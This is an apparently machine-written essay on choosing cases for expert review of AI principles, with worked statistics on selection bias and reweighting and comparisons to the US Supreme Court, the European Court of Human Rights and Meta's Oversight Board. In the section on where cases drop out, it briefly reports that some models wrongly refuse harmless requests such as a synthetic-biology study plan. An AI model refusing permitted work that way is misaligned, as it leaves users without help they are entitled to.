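Staged plans usually collect crowd judgments before expert ones, but experts have no special authority on some questions, such as whether an assistant should be allowed to swear back at users who swear at it, or how blunt it should be about a poem that someone shows it. A linguist or a literary critic could add something, but the answers depend mostly on what people are willing to accept. More raters would therefore improve the verdict, while a panel would only substitute the tastes of four people.

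Many cases combine both kinds of question, and it helps to separate them. In the case of the father who copied his daughter's messages, a psychologist can say whether a month of eating little and skipping football practice is a warning sign, and how secret monitoring tends to affect trust. A large group of parents and teenagers can say whether they would accept an assistant that interprets such messages. If the specialists see little danger in either course, the public's view should decide. If they see a sign of serious illness that most raters missed, a majority vote shouldn't override their judgment.

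A crowd's judgment of what is acceptable also depends on who is in the crowd. Adults may readily approve of reading a teenager's messages, and a group without teenagers can't show what teenagers would accept. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core criteria often reflect the participants' dominant views. The crowd also shouldn't have the final say on a principle meant to protect a minority from the majority. If most raters enjoyed jokes about a small religious group, that wouldn't show that the assistant should tell such jokes.

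## Correcting for the bias that selection introduces

The 53 cases that reach the experts under the $60,000 plan are not typical of the 10,000 in the pool, because AI screening picked 40 of them for looking difficult. The writers can use the verdicts to see where the principles fail on those cases, but not to read off directly how often the principles fail across the pool. A developer who reported the panel's results as the failure rate for the whole pool would make the principles look much worse than they are.

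### Where cases drop out

Selection begins when a model writes the pool of requests. Zhang and colleagues lost nearly a tenth of the requests in their stress test at this stage, and the losses weren't random. They acknowledge that safety measures blocked many of the high-risk requests they tried to generate, so genuine biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. Harmless requests that some models wrongly refuse, such as the study plan for synthetic biology, stayed in the pool. A panel that saw only this pool could reasonably recommend a more permissive rule without seeing the cases that justify the strict one.

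Screening can make this worse. Suppose a developer asks a model to write 100 dangerous and 100 harmless biology requests, and it refuses to write 80 of the dangerous ones. The screen then flags half of the harmless requests, because some models refuse them and others don't, but only a tenth of the remaining dangerous ones, because nearly every model refuses those. The flagged set contains 50 harmless requests and two dangerous ones. If the panel reviews a random quarter of these 52, it has about a 44% chance of seeing any dangerous request.

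People shape the final stage too, for example by dropping a case that is too long or that none of the available experts understands.

A developer can correct for the screening and the final draw by giving more weight to verdicts on cases that were less likely to be selected, provided every case had some chance of selection. Weighting can't replace dangerous requests that the model refused to write. If the model had refused four in five at random, each remaining request could count as five, but it presumably refused the worst ones. It is better to have specialists write the missing cases under suitable security and to treat those cases as a separate group.

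### Reweighting the 53 verdicts

The correction is simplest if the developer draws at random within each group. Leaving the crowd ratings aside for now, suppose the developer draws 40 cases by lot from the 1,000 that the screening flagged and 13 by lot from the other 9,000. The panel finds a fault in the text in 20 of the flagged cases and in one of the others. (These numbers are also invented, and they replace the earlier assumption that 200 cases in the pool are useful.)

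| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the pool | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases heard | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| Faults found | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Share of heard cases with a fault | 50% | 7.7% | 39.6% |
| Pool cases that each verdict stands for | 25 | 692 | |
| Estimated faults in the pool | 500 | 692 | 1,192 |

The raw rate is 39.6%, but the estimated 1,192 faults in 10,000 cases give a rate of only 11.9%. More of these faults are outside the flagged group than inside it because the unflagged group is nine times as large. A flagged case is still 6.5 times as likely as an unflagged one to reveal a fault, so this doesn't mean the screening failed.

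However, the figure of 692 depends on a single verdict. The estimate for the whole pool would have been 5.0% if the panel had found no faults in the 13 unflagged cases it reviewed, and 18.8% if it had found two. The 95% confidence interval for one fault in 13 runs from roughly 0.2% to 36%, so the unflagged group could contain between about 18 and 3,200 faults.

Triage is still a good way to find faults. If the true fault rate is 11.9%, using the whole budget on 80 random cases would find 9 or 10 faults, compared with 21 under triage. But triage makes the rate harder to measure. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for 53 cases drawn at random from the whole pool. To measure the rate as precisely as possible, the developer would give about 44 of the 53 hearings to unflagged cases. That would cut the standard error to about 4.0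 points, but the panel would find only about eight faults.

The 13 unflagged cases are the docket's random audit share, drawn by lot from all the cases that triage did not flag. A sample this small can reveal a large failure in the screening but can't measure a small one. Even if the panel found nothing wrong, the true fault rate among unflagged cases could plausibly be as high as 21%. Combining audits from several rounds would give a more precise estimate. Six dockets would give 78 audited cases, and if six of those had faults, the interval would be roughly 3% to 16%. This works only if the screening stays the same, and the writers would have to check whether their revisions had already removed the earlier faults.

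### Weighting by selection probability

When cases have many different chances of reaching the panel, the same correction works case by case:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of y/π over the cases heard

N is the size of the pool, y is 1 if the panel finds a fault and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the case's selection probability, its chance of reaching the panel. A flagged case had a probability of 40/1,000, or 0.04, so its verdict counts 25 times. An unflagged case had a probability of 13/9,000, so its verdict counts about 692 times. The estimate is correct on average because a case that the panel would hear in one draw out of 25 counts 25 times when the panel hears it.

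The formula fails for a case with a selection probability of zero, because the panel would never hear it however often the developer repeated the draw. On average, the estimate falls short by exactly what such cases would have contributed. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives this error for a model's average loss, and the same result applies to faults. If the panel had heard only flagged cases, the formula would give 500 faults in 10,000, or 5.0%, and nobody could tell from the verdicts that another 692 were missing.

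A plan can easily give some cases zero probability of expert review by accident. In the full $60,000 plan, the experts review only cases that crowd raters have marked, which would exclude about 450 of the 500 randomly chosen cases. The developer can fix this by also sending the panel a few unmarked cases, chosen at random.

A docket taken from the top of a ranked list has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random from all the remaining cases with some fixed probability at each step, and otherwise taking the case that ranks first. Because the panel never hears a case twice, the probabilities change as the pool shrinks. The team therefore multiplies the result at step m by

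v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

and averages the M results. Here M is the total number of verdicts, and q is the probability of picking that case at that step. With 10,000 cases, 53 hearings and a one-in-four chance of a random pick, the top-ranked case gets a weight of about 0.005 at the first step, and any other case gets about 4. In the final average, the other case stands for about 750 cases, while the top-ranked case stands only for itself. If the developer hears the 40 highest-ranked cases instead of 40 random flagged ones, their verdicts therefore reveal very little about the 960 flagged cases that missed the cut. Those 960 would have to go into the lottery too.

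Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting for selection bias helps when fitting simple models such as linear regression, but can be useless or harmful when training neural networks on little data, where the bias can improve performance on new examples. So a developer could reasonably train a model on unweighted verdicts and use the weights only to report a rate.

### Adding a model's predictions

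Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from a model's prediction, f, for every case in the pool, and use the verdicts to correct those predictions. A case that the panel doesn't hear contributes f. A case that it does hear contributes

f + (y − f)/π

and the estimate is the average contribution over the whole pool. Suppose π is 0.04. If the model predicts no fault and the panel finds one, the case contributes 0 + 1/0.04 = 25. If the model predicts a fault and the panel finds none, the case contributes 1 − 1/0.04 = −24. These large corrections balance out over repeated draws, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor.

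If every case has the same selection probability, this reduces to the previous section's method for correcting AI scores with a few expert ones. Zrnic and Candès instead make the probability proportional to the model's uncertainty, so more of the verdicts go to cases the model is likely to get wrong. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, this could save over 80% of the labels classical methods need.

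Savings that large require accurate predictions and a reliable measure of uncertainty, so they are unlikely for hard cases. In Lail's dice experiment, a model's stated confidence was highest when it had no relevant information. Confident mistakes make the estimate less precise because each one adds (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) to the variance calculation. For a wrong prediction, that is 1 when π is 0.5 and 99 when π is 0.01. Cases that all the models get wrong would often have a low probability of selection, so the estimate would jump whenever the panel happened to hear one. Setting a minimum probability for every case limits these jumps.

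*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) keeps the same formula and budget but tunes the selection probabilities. Zrnic and Candès meet their budget only on average, because they decide at random, separately for each case, whether to collect a label. A plan for 53 hearings could easily produce 60, which would cost an extra $5,250. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) deals with samples whose size is set in advance.

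### Selective labels

All these corrections need known selection probabilities, but often nobody knows them, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the usual example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have missed his court date or committed another crime. A tool that predicts these outcomes can be trained only on defendants who were released before trial.

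The problem arises in many other fields. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child welfare, some outcomes exist only for the families that officials chose to investigate. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists content moderation and financial auditing among the affected fields.

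Developers of AI principles have an advantage here, because they can easily obtain a missing verdict by asking a panel to rule on the case, whatever the assistant did. But they can't easily learn the consequences of responses the assistant never gave. If the assistant always declines to interpret a daughter's messages for her father, developers will have no record of what happens to families when it agrees.

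Selection also biases estimates when the chooser relies on something nobody recorded. Suppose a pool contains 100 requests from parents about a child's messages, and experts would find a fault in all 20 that mention signs of illness and in none of the other 80. A staff member who notices illness but records only the topic sends the panel 18 of the 20 and two of the 80. The panel finds a fault in 18 of its 20 cases, so if the developer weights these verdicts by topic, the estimate is 90 faults in 100 requests, when there are really 20.

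*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the data support a single estimate. The recorded facts must account for the selection, and every kind of case must have had a real chance of selection. Without these conditions, the paper derives only a range of possible values. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the recorded facts account for the selection. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of the gaps in the data, which helps only if those decisions are sound.

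Another approach, in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), uses the fact that people choose differently, so one may have let through a case that another would have stopped. But the researchers concede that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong. A developer who controls which cases go to experts has a much easier option: choosing some cases at random and recording each case's probability of being selected.

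### Why trials are unrepresentative

Courts see a selected set of disputes because many disputes settle first. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered an influential account of which ones go to trial, and Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), review how well it has held up. In the model, each dispute has a position on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard but estimate the position with some error. They go to trial only if

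P₁ − P₂ > (C − S)/J

P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake. If the condition doesn't hold, some settlement leaves both sides at least as well off as a trial.

The two sides are most likely to disagree enough to justify a trial when the case is close. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's falls one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then sees a 50% chance of a plaintiff win, and the defendant sees a 16% chance. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the same difference about the facts would give chances of about 2% and 0.1%. That gap is too small to justify a trial, so clear cases settle. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the share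 of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50% wherever the legal standard lies, if both sides have equal stakes.

The evidence largely confirms that trials aren't a random sample of disputes. In one study, experts reviewed medical malpractice claim files, and 23% of the claims without a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 10% of the claims with one. Klerman tested for selection using thirteenth-century private prosecutions, because for a time judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 37% of those cases, compared with 82% of the cases that hadn't settled. However, a study of New York injury lawyers' fee records found little or no selection.

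The 50% prediction has less empirical support, since nearly all studies find a different win rate. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's claim that win rates reveal nothing about the law. In practice, selection is only partial, so win rates still provide some information about the law.

A disagreement filter passes close cases and discards clear ones, rather like the condition for a trial. Suppose a panel rejects the text's answer in half of this year's flagged cases. The writers fix those faults, the filter finds a new set of close cases, and next year the panel again rejects half. The text may have improved a great deal even though the rejection rate stayed the same. Auditing a random share of cases, drawn the same way each year, could reveal that improvement.

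### Rules made from vivid cases

Weighting can correct a percentage but not the impression that a striking case leaves on the people who write the rules. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argues that judges who make a rule while deciding a dispute tend to treat that dispute as typical of the cases the rule will cover. He relies on psychological research showing that people overestimate how common an event is if it comes easily to mind, stay too close to the first example they consider, and focus on the features that example makes prominent. He thinks having to decide the case strengthens these effects.

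One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 case in which an Alabama official used a libel suit against critics from the civil rights movement and the press. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win such suits. Schauer doubts that the Court would have adopted the rule without those facts, though he doesn't claim that it is wrong. He notes that no other country endorsed it in the next forty years. Another example is a 1999 case in which the Court set a general standard for expert testimony while considering an expert who blamed a manufacturer for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tire. Schauer admits that his examples may themselves be unrepresentative.

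He also points out that a rule can be right 99% of the time and still look bad if courts see only the other 1%. A panel that hears mostly flagged cases can get a similarly skewed view. In the example of the 53 verdicts, it finds a fault in half of the flagged cases, although an estimated 88% of the cases in the pool have none. The writers may then keep changing a text that mostly works.

Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), replies that people who draft rules without cases make mistakes too, because they fail to foresee how others will use the rules. Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, but litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. The Endangered Species Act led to an order that protected a small fish by stopping a nearly finished dam. Rachlinski concludes that neither method is better in general. Sherwin, in *Judges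 as Rulemakers* (2006), finds Schauer persuasive about the risks but thinks he may be too hard on the common law.

Concrete examples can also help people reason. Rachlinski describes a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Fewer than 25% get it right, but about 75% do when the same puzzle is about who in a bar might be drinking underage. The familiar setting probably matters as much as the concreteness, but the result suggests that writers will miss violations if they study the text only in the abstract.

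Cases are therefore valuable for finding a fault in a rule, and Schauer's warning applies mainly to redrafting it. Suppose the panel hears a version of the father's request in which the messages reveal that his daughter plans to run away. Its members will probably want the assistant to interpret the messages, and the writers might draft a rule that lets any parent paste in any child's messages. The case exposes a gap, but it doesn't show that most parents who ask have as good a reason. Before adopting the rule, the writers can try it on a random sample of parents' requests, a test that courts can't easily run on future disputes.

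### Working rules

A developer should record each case's selection probability before the panel hears the case, because the probability is often impossible to reconstruct later. The record should include the screen's version and threshold, the group the case came from, and every request the generator refused to write. If staff add a case by hand, its verdict should represent only that case in any estimate.

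The random audit share should be drawn from all cases with no other route to the panel, including flagged cases that weren't selected and cases that crowd raters passed over. Staff shouldn't replace a dull case with a more interesting one, since a run of dull cases is evidence that the screening works. It also makes sense not to tell the experts which cases were drawn at random, because they may look harder for a fault if they know the screen flagged a case.

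Flagged cases are for finding faults, so their raw results should never be used to estimate how often the principles fail. A report on the 53 verdicts should list all 21 faults and put the rate at about 12%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 37%. It should also state that this rate describes the pool of generated cases, which may differ a good deal from users' actual requests.

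## How courts choose which cases to hear

Courts have long received more disputes than their judges could hear. The United States Supreme Court turns away nearly every case, usually without giving a reason. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, has to dispose of every application, so it mainly decides which ones to take first and how much attention to give them.

### From petition to hearing

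A party that loses in a lower court asks the Supreme Court for a hearing by filing a petition for certiorari, an order that calls a case up for review. The U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) counts 3,856 filings in the term that began in October 2024, about two-thirds of them on the docket for people who can't afford the fees. The justices heard argument in 73 cases, or one for every 53 filings. That ratio only approximates petitioners' success rate, because the report gives the number of cases argued, not the number granted, and some of the 73 came from petitions filed a term earlier.

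Most justices share their clerks' work on petitions through the clerks' pool, which began in the 1970s. One clerk writes a memo for all the participating justices that summarizes the case and recommends granting or denying review. The chief justice then circulates a discuss list of petitions that seem worth discussing, and any other justice can add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion. Caldeira and Wright, in *The Discuss List*, argue that choosing cases for this list is as political as the later decision to grant a hearing.

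The justices vote on the listed petitions in a private conference. Under the rule of four, four of the nine can force a hearing, but winning the case still takes a majority (Cameron, Segal and Songer, *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, 2000).

The low thresholds greatly help cases that only a minority of justices finds important. Suppose each justice independently has a 30% chance of thinking that a case deserves a hearing. There is then a 96% chance that at least one of the nine will want to discuss it and a 27% chance that at least four will vote to hear it, but only a 10% chance that a majority will.

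### One memo for most of the Court

The pool saves a lot of work. If seven justices' offices share 3,856 petitions, each office writes about 550 memos instead of reviewing all of them. But most of the justices then start from the same summary of each petition, usually written by someone only a few years out of law school. Justice John Paul Stevens, who stayed out of the pool, thought it made clerks too cautious. A clerk who recommends a hearing risks having the case turn out badly in front of the whole Court, while hardly anyone notices when a clerk advises against a good case.

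A shared memo also removes the protection of independent readers, since if its writer misses a point, every justice who relies on it may miss it too. Some checks remain, because justices in the pool can ask their own clerks to check a memo, and justices outside the pool do their own screening.

A developer creates the same weakness by having one model summarize every hard case for its reviewers. Showing reviewers the original text would help, and so would having a different model summarize the cases just below the cutoff.

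### Conflicts between courts and between models

Under its own rules, the Supreme Court grants review only for "compelling reasons", according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10*. The first reason listed is that a federal court of appeals has contradicted another "on the same important matter". A conflict with a state's highest court on an important federal question also counts. The list doesn't bind the justices. *Certiorari in Important Cases* points out that they could hear only bankruptcy, patent and tax cases if they wanted, but that in practice conflict is the dominant standard.

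Even so, many conflicts go unresolved, which leaves different rules in force in different regions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* found nearly 100 that emerged or widened in 2025 and were still open at the time of the report. The Court hears fewer cases than that in a term. *Which Splits?* adds that the Court increasingly leaves conflicts unresolved for longer, while much of its docket goes to cases that involve no conflict, such as those that offer a chance to overrule a precedent.

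In 1990, for example, the Court declined to decide whether a judge may base a sentence on testimony from the trial of the defendant's co-conspirators. One court of appeals had allowed this, and another had held that it violated the defendant's rights. Justice White dissented in *Beaulieu v. United States* because he wanted to resolve the conflict.

A conflict between courts is usually better evidence that a text is unclear than disagreement among models, because the courts were applying the same law, whereas models from different companies follow different specifications. Courts also publish their reasons, so a reader can see which words or facts divided them, while a model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to why it disagreed.

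Court cases also have real parties, who look hard for facts and arguments because they stand to lose something. When five models answer the father, nobody argues his daughter's side. Judges reach their views more independently than models that share training data and often repeat each other's mistakes, even though judges read one another's opinions and had similar legal training.

Conflict between courts also does harm, because people in different regions live under different versions of one law. Settling the question therefore has some value even if either answer would be acceptable. A split among models in a developer's private tests harms nobody, so it matters only if it helps the writers find a fault in the text or if users of the same assistant get different answers to the same question.

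Lawyers know that conflicts attract the Court's attention, so they claim a lot of them. Cameron and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Ulmer in which more than half of all petitions claimed a conflict with precedent, and more than a tenth claimed six or more. Ulmer tried to separate the real conflicts from those that were only claimed, and found that a real conflict was the most important factor in explaining which petitions the Court granted. His sorting is hard to repeat because it depended on his own judgment. Still, the difference between claimed and real conflicts is a good reason to check a high disagreement score before granting a hearing.

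### Waiting for more rulings

The Court often waits to take up a new question until several lower courts have ruled on it, a practice lawyers call percolation. In *Box v. Planned Parenthood*, an abortion case mentioned in *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021), the Court declined to answer one question because it thought further lower-court rulings would help.

Two arguments for waiting are that the justices decide better after reading several judges' attempts to resolve the issue, and that the process benefits the federal courts as a whole. Coenen and Davis conclude that both benefits depend heavily on the issue and the context. Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat the decision as a problem of when to stop waiting. The Court learns something from each new ruling, but once lower courts disagree, every further delay does some harm.

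The harm from delay is easier to see when an AI system is already in use. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests a month under a rule that has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and each wrong answer does one unit of harm. Keeping the rule would cause an expected 300 units of harm a month. A panel that is right 85% of the time would reduce this to 150. If the panel first observed the system for a month, its accuracy would rise to 90%, and the expected harm would fall to 100 units a month from then on. The table gives the total expected harm under three plans.

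| Plan | Over 3 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the case now | 450 | 1,800 |
| Wait a month, then hear it | 500 | 1,400 |
| Hear it now and again after a month | 350 | 1,250 |

Waiting does better than a single immediate hearing if the rule will stay in force for more than four months. The third plan does best over both periods and requires only one extra hearing. The Supreme Court is reluctant to reverse itself soon after a ruling, but a developer can label a verdict provisional and set a date for revisiting it. If a wrong answer could lead to someone's death, the developer should hear the case at once, or at least adopt a cautious temporary rule.

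The example assumes that the panel learns something from a month of observation, which may not be true. Courts of appeals can try different rules at the same time in different regions, but an assistant normally applies one rule to everyone. Justice Clarence Thomas worried that nationwide injunctions kept legal questions from percolating through the courts. A model update has the same effect, because it applies one company's answer to all its users at once.

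A developer could get some of the benefit by giving the same case to three small panels that don't see each other's reasons, then sending all three opinions to a larger panel. This would take more expert time than a single hearing, so it makes sense only for a few important questions.

### Briefs from outside groups

Interest groups can file briefs in cases where they aren't a party. In *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court*, Caldeira and Wright (1988) tested whether these briefs affect which cases the Court hears. They examined all 1,906 petitions for certiorari on the paid docket in the 1982 term, of which the Court granted 145, or 7.6%. Outside groups had filed at least one brief on 148 of the petitions, and the Court granted 54 of those, or 36%. When no outside group filed a brief, it granted 5%.

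The link remained after Caldeira and Wright accounted for other influences, such as conflicts between lower courts. Even briefs that urged the Court not to hear a case made a hearing more likely, though the effect was weaker. Caldeira and Wright conclude that a brief, whatever it argues, mainly signals that the case matters to many people. *Court Procedures*, a textbook chapter, reports newer data that also show that briefs have an influence.

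The figures don't prove that the briefs caused the extra grants. Groups presumably spend their money on petitions that already look important or likely to succeed, and statistical controls may not capture everything an experienced lawyer notices. Caldeira and Wright consider it healthy for the Court to respond to organized interests, but some people affected by a ruling lack the money or organization to file a brief. A developer that ranked cases by the number of complaints from organized groups would probably hear more from app makers than from fourteen-year-olds.

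### Using review to audit lower courts

The political scientist H. W. Perry interviewed justices and clerks for *Deciding to Decide* (1991). According to Cameron and colleagues, the justices emphasized finding "good" cases that had percolated well, but clerks also often talked about the need to "slap the wrist" of a judge below. Perry distinguished signals, which people can manipulate, from indices, which they can't. A lawyer's claim that a conflict exists is a signal, while the fact that police searched a home rather than a car is an index.

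Cameron and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the Supreme Court uses review to keep lower courts in line. In the model, a court must decide whether a police search was too intrusive for the evidence to be admitted. The Supreme Court can easily see some facts, such as whether the police had a warrant. Other facts, such as whether the police had good grounds for suspicion, require careful reading, which only the lower court has done.

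Suppose the Supreme Court is more conservative than the lower court, and so more willing to admit evidence. If the lower court admits the evidence, the Supreme Court has no reason to review the ruling, because even a court inclined to exclude the evidence found the search acceptable. If the lower court excludes the evidence, it may have had good reasons or merely followed its own preferences. The Supreme Court accepts the exclusion if the visible facts show a very intrusive search. Otherwise it reviews such rulings at random, just often enough that the lower court gains nothing by departing from the Supreme Court's rule.

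The required rate follows from the lower court's losses. Admitting evidence that it would like to exclude costs it 1 unit. Excluding the evidence costs nothing if the Supreme Court doesn't review the case, but costs 1 + ε if it does, where ε is the embarrassment of a reversal. The two choices are equally attractive when

review rate × (1 + ε) = 1

If ε is 0.5, the review rate is two-thirds. If a reversal is twice as embarrassing, a rate of one-half is enough.

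To test the model, the researchers drew a random sample of more than 1,100 published search decisions by courts of appeals. The Supreme Court had reviewed only 18 of them, so the researchers added all the other search cases it had reviewed, then gave reviewed cases less weight in the analysis to restore their true share. A developer needs the same kind of correction for a docket full of flagged cases. The final test used 273 appealed cases from 1972 to 1986, when the Supreme Court was more conservative on searches than most of the courts below it.

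When the lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review rose from close to zero to about 15% as searches became more intrusive. When a relatively liberal judge had written an opinion excluding the evidence, the chance was about 50% however intrusive the search was. When a more conservative judge had written the opinion excluding it, the chance fell from about 50% to 18% as searches became more intrusive.

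The first contrast is strong evidence for the model. The drop from 50% to 18% is weaker evidence because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cameron and colleagues also estimated judges' leanings roughly, from facts such as who appointed them and whether they had been prosecutors. They studied only one area of law under one chief justice. Their model leaves out cases the Court takes to make new law, which are closer to what writers of AI principles need.

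The idea is still useful for AI screening. In the stress test, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to answers more often than o3 did, so o3's objections are more informative than Claude 4 Sonnet's, and its approvals are less informative. A developer could skip most human reviews of cases where a model goes against its usual tendency, and have people review a random share of the cases where it follows that tendency.

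Developers could also track each screening model's record. Lindquist, Haire and Songer find in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals* that, when choosing cases, the Supreme Court considers how often a circuit's judges dissent and how often the Court has reversed that circuit. Reversals are less likely to deter screening models than judges, since a reversal doesn't affect a model unless the developer uses the result in training.

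Lower courts can also avoid review. *Gaming Certiorari* describes how judges who dislike being reversed can hide a difficult issue so that the Supreme Court needs more effort to review it. A hard case that is long and messy can likewise hide a fault, without anyone intending it, if reviewers skip it for a simpler one.

### Ranking by urgency in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against 46 states. It adopted a priority policy in 2009 and revised its categories in 2017. The table shows the seven categories from *The Court's Priority Policy* and the backlog at the end of 2025 from the court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026).

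| Category | Applications | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| I | Urgent, such as a risk to life or health, or to a child's well-being | 610 |
| II | Important for the whole system or of general interest | 124 |
| III | Core rights, with direct threats to physical integrity and dignity | 10,067 |
| IV | Other applications that may be well founded | 6,658 |
| V | Issues that earlier judgments have settled | 30,047 |
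| VI–VII | Doubtful or clearly inadmissible | 5,958 |

The court disposed of 38,573 applications in 2025. Single judges rejected 27,488 of them, while the court delivered only 914 judgments, many covering several applications. The backlog fell to 53,450 by the end of the year. It had grown to 59,800 by the end of October 2026, after a 22% rise in new applications, according to the European Court's *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026).

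This system and certiorari would treat the father's request differently. A child's well-being could put it in the top category in Strasbourg, even if the judges learned nothing new from answering it. The U.S. Supreme Court would probably turn it away unless lower courts had disagreed about such requests. The European approach is better for settling urgent cases, while the American one is better for finding questions whose answers will guide other decisions.

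Ranking by urgency can leave an important case waiting for years because nobody is in danger. By 2021, Category IV held about 17,800 applications, which took an average of five to six years to process. In *A Court that matters/Une Cour qui compte* (2021), the European Court announced that it would pick out "impact" cases from this group and decide them sooner. A case can qualify if it might change or clarify the law, touches on moral or social issues, or raises a new or otherwise significant human rights question. The judges may then consider media coverage and political sensitivity. The court had identified about 650 such cases at that point.

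The average time for an impact case has since fallen from 64 to 28 months, according to the European Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the goal is 18 months. Category IV as a whole has shrunk by more than half. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the new label, since the court also simplified its handling of the other cases in the category.

The European Court of Human Rights publishes its criteria for giving cases priority, but they are broad enough to cover a large share of human rights disputes. Strasbourg Observers (2021) criticized the court for denying priority to academics who had filed cases against Turkey in 2017. In its letter, the court cited the "current state of the proceedings", although the cases appeared to meet its published criteria. Publishing criteria doesn't help applicants much if the court doesn't explain how it applied them.

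### What carries over to AI cases

Letting a minority force a hearing, without giving it power over the verdict, would also work well for choosing which cases go to experts. If six people review a shortlist, two votes could be enough to send a case to the experts, and any one reviewer could stop a case from being dropped without discussion. Each reviewer could have a limited number of such votes to keep the docket from filling up.

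Publishing criteria is also worth copying, provided the developer gives a short reason whenever it rejects a case that appears to meet them. This would be hard for the Supreme Court, which receives thousands of petitions a year, but a developer could write reasons only for the cases that reached its final shortlist.

Courts also look for cases where the result depends on the question they want to answer. The father's request isn't such a case until someone settles whether he has custody. A developer can add that fact but should also keep the original version, because real requests often lack such details and the assistant needs a rule for those.

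The Supreme Court can also correct some errors without full briefing and argument. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2024) uses a formal model to show that a quick reversal that takes the Court no effort can make lower courts comply more but can also distort their decisions. A developer could similarly have two experts confirm an obvious fault in a written note and save the full panel for harder questions. Both experts should have to agree, because what looks like an obvious fault to one may not be a fault.

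The biggest difference is that courts have to wait for litigants, while a developer can write the case it needs. Most disputes settle before trial, as in Priest and Klein's model, and the question a court most wants to answer may never reach it. If a verdict on a twelve-year-old would be more useful than one on a fourteen-year-old under Callander and Clark's model, the developer can change the girl's age in a minute. The developer can also put two versions that differ in one fact before the same panel on the same day.

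Because of this freedom, the developer doesn't have to wait long for the right case, but it loses the surprises that litigants bring. They raise problems that no judge thought of, and they object when the other side leaves out an awkward fact. If the developer writes every case itself, the docket will contain only problems that its staff could think of or its models could generate. It therefore makes sense to reserve some places for real requests and cases from outsiders, and to ask someone with the daughter's interests in mind to read the file before the experts do.

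## How Meta's Oversight Board chooses its cases

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer than any court to what a developer of AI principles needs. It tests one company's written rules on difficult cases, explains its decisions and recommends changes to those rules. It also chooses from far more cases than the U.S. Supreme Court or the European Court of Human Rights.

### From appeal to panel

According to the Oversight Board (2024), people who disagree with Meta's decision about content on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted the company's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2022) sets out the next steps:

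1. Staff filter the appeals and referrals, using general criteria from the Board and narrower ones from its Case Selection Committee.
2. Staff read the cases that pass and give the committee a longlist, with statistics on both the longlist and the cases they left out.
3. The committee picks a shortlist. It can change its narrower criteria if it wants more cases.
4. Meta's lawyers review the shortlist and can exclude cases that the bylaws make ineligible, such as those where a review could lead to criminal liability. Staff keep count of the exclusions.
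5. Staff summarize the remaining cases, and the committee chooses among them. It aims for consensus but needs only a simple majority.
6. A panel of five Board members, at least one of them from the region the content mainly affects, decides each case. The full Board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel.

The committee that selects cases has at least five members, who rotate every three months, so no group controls the docket for long. Selecting a case takes a majority, which is harder to reach than the four of nine votes needed at the Supreme Court. If each member or justice independently has a 30% chance of favoring a case, at least three of five members will favor it about 16% of the time, and at least four of nine justices will about 27% of the time.

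The statistics on rejected cases are a useful safeguard because the committee could learn from them, for instance, that no appeals in Burmese reached the longlist. But it couldn't tell from them that staff had misread a particular Burmese post, so a developer who copied this step would still need to set aside a share of cases for random audit. The staff summaries carry the same risk as the Supreme Court's shared memos.

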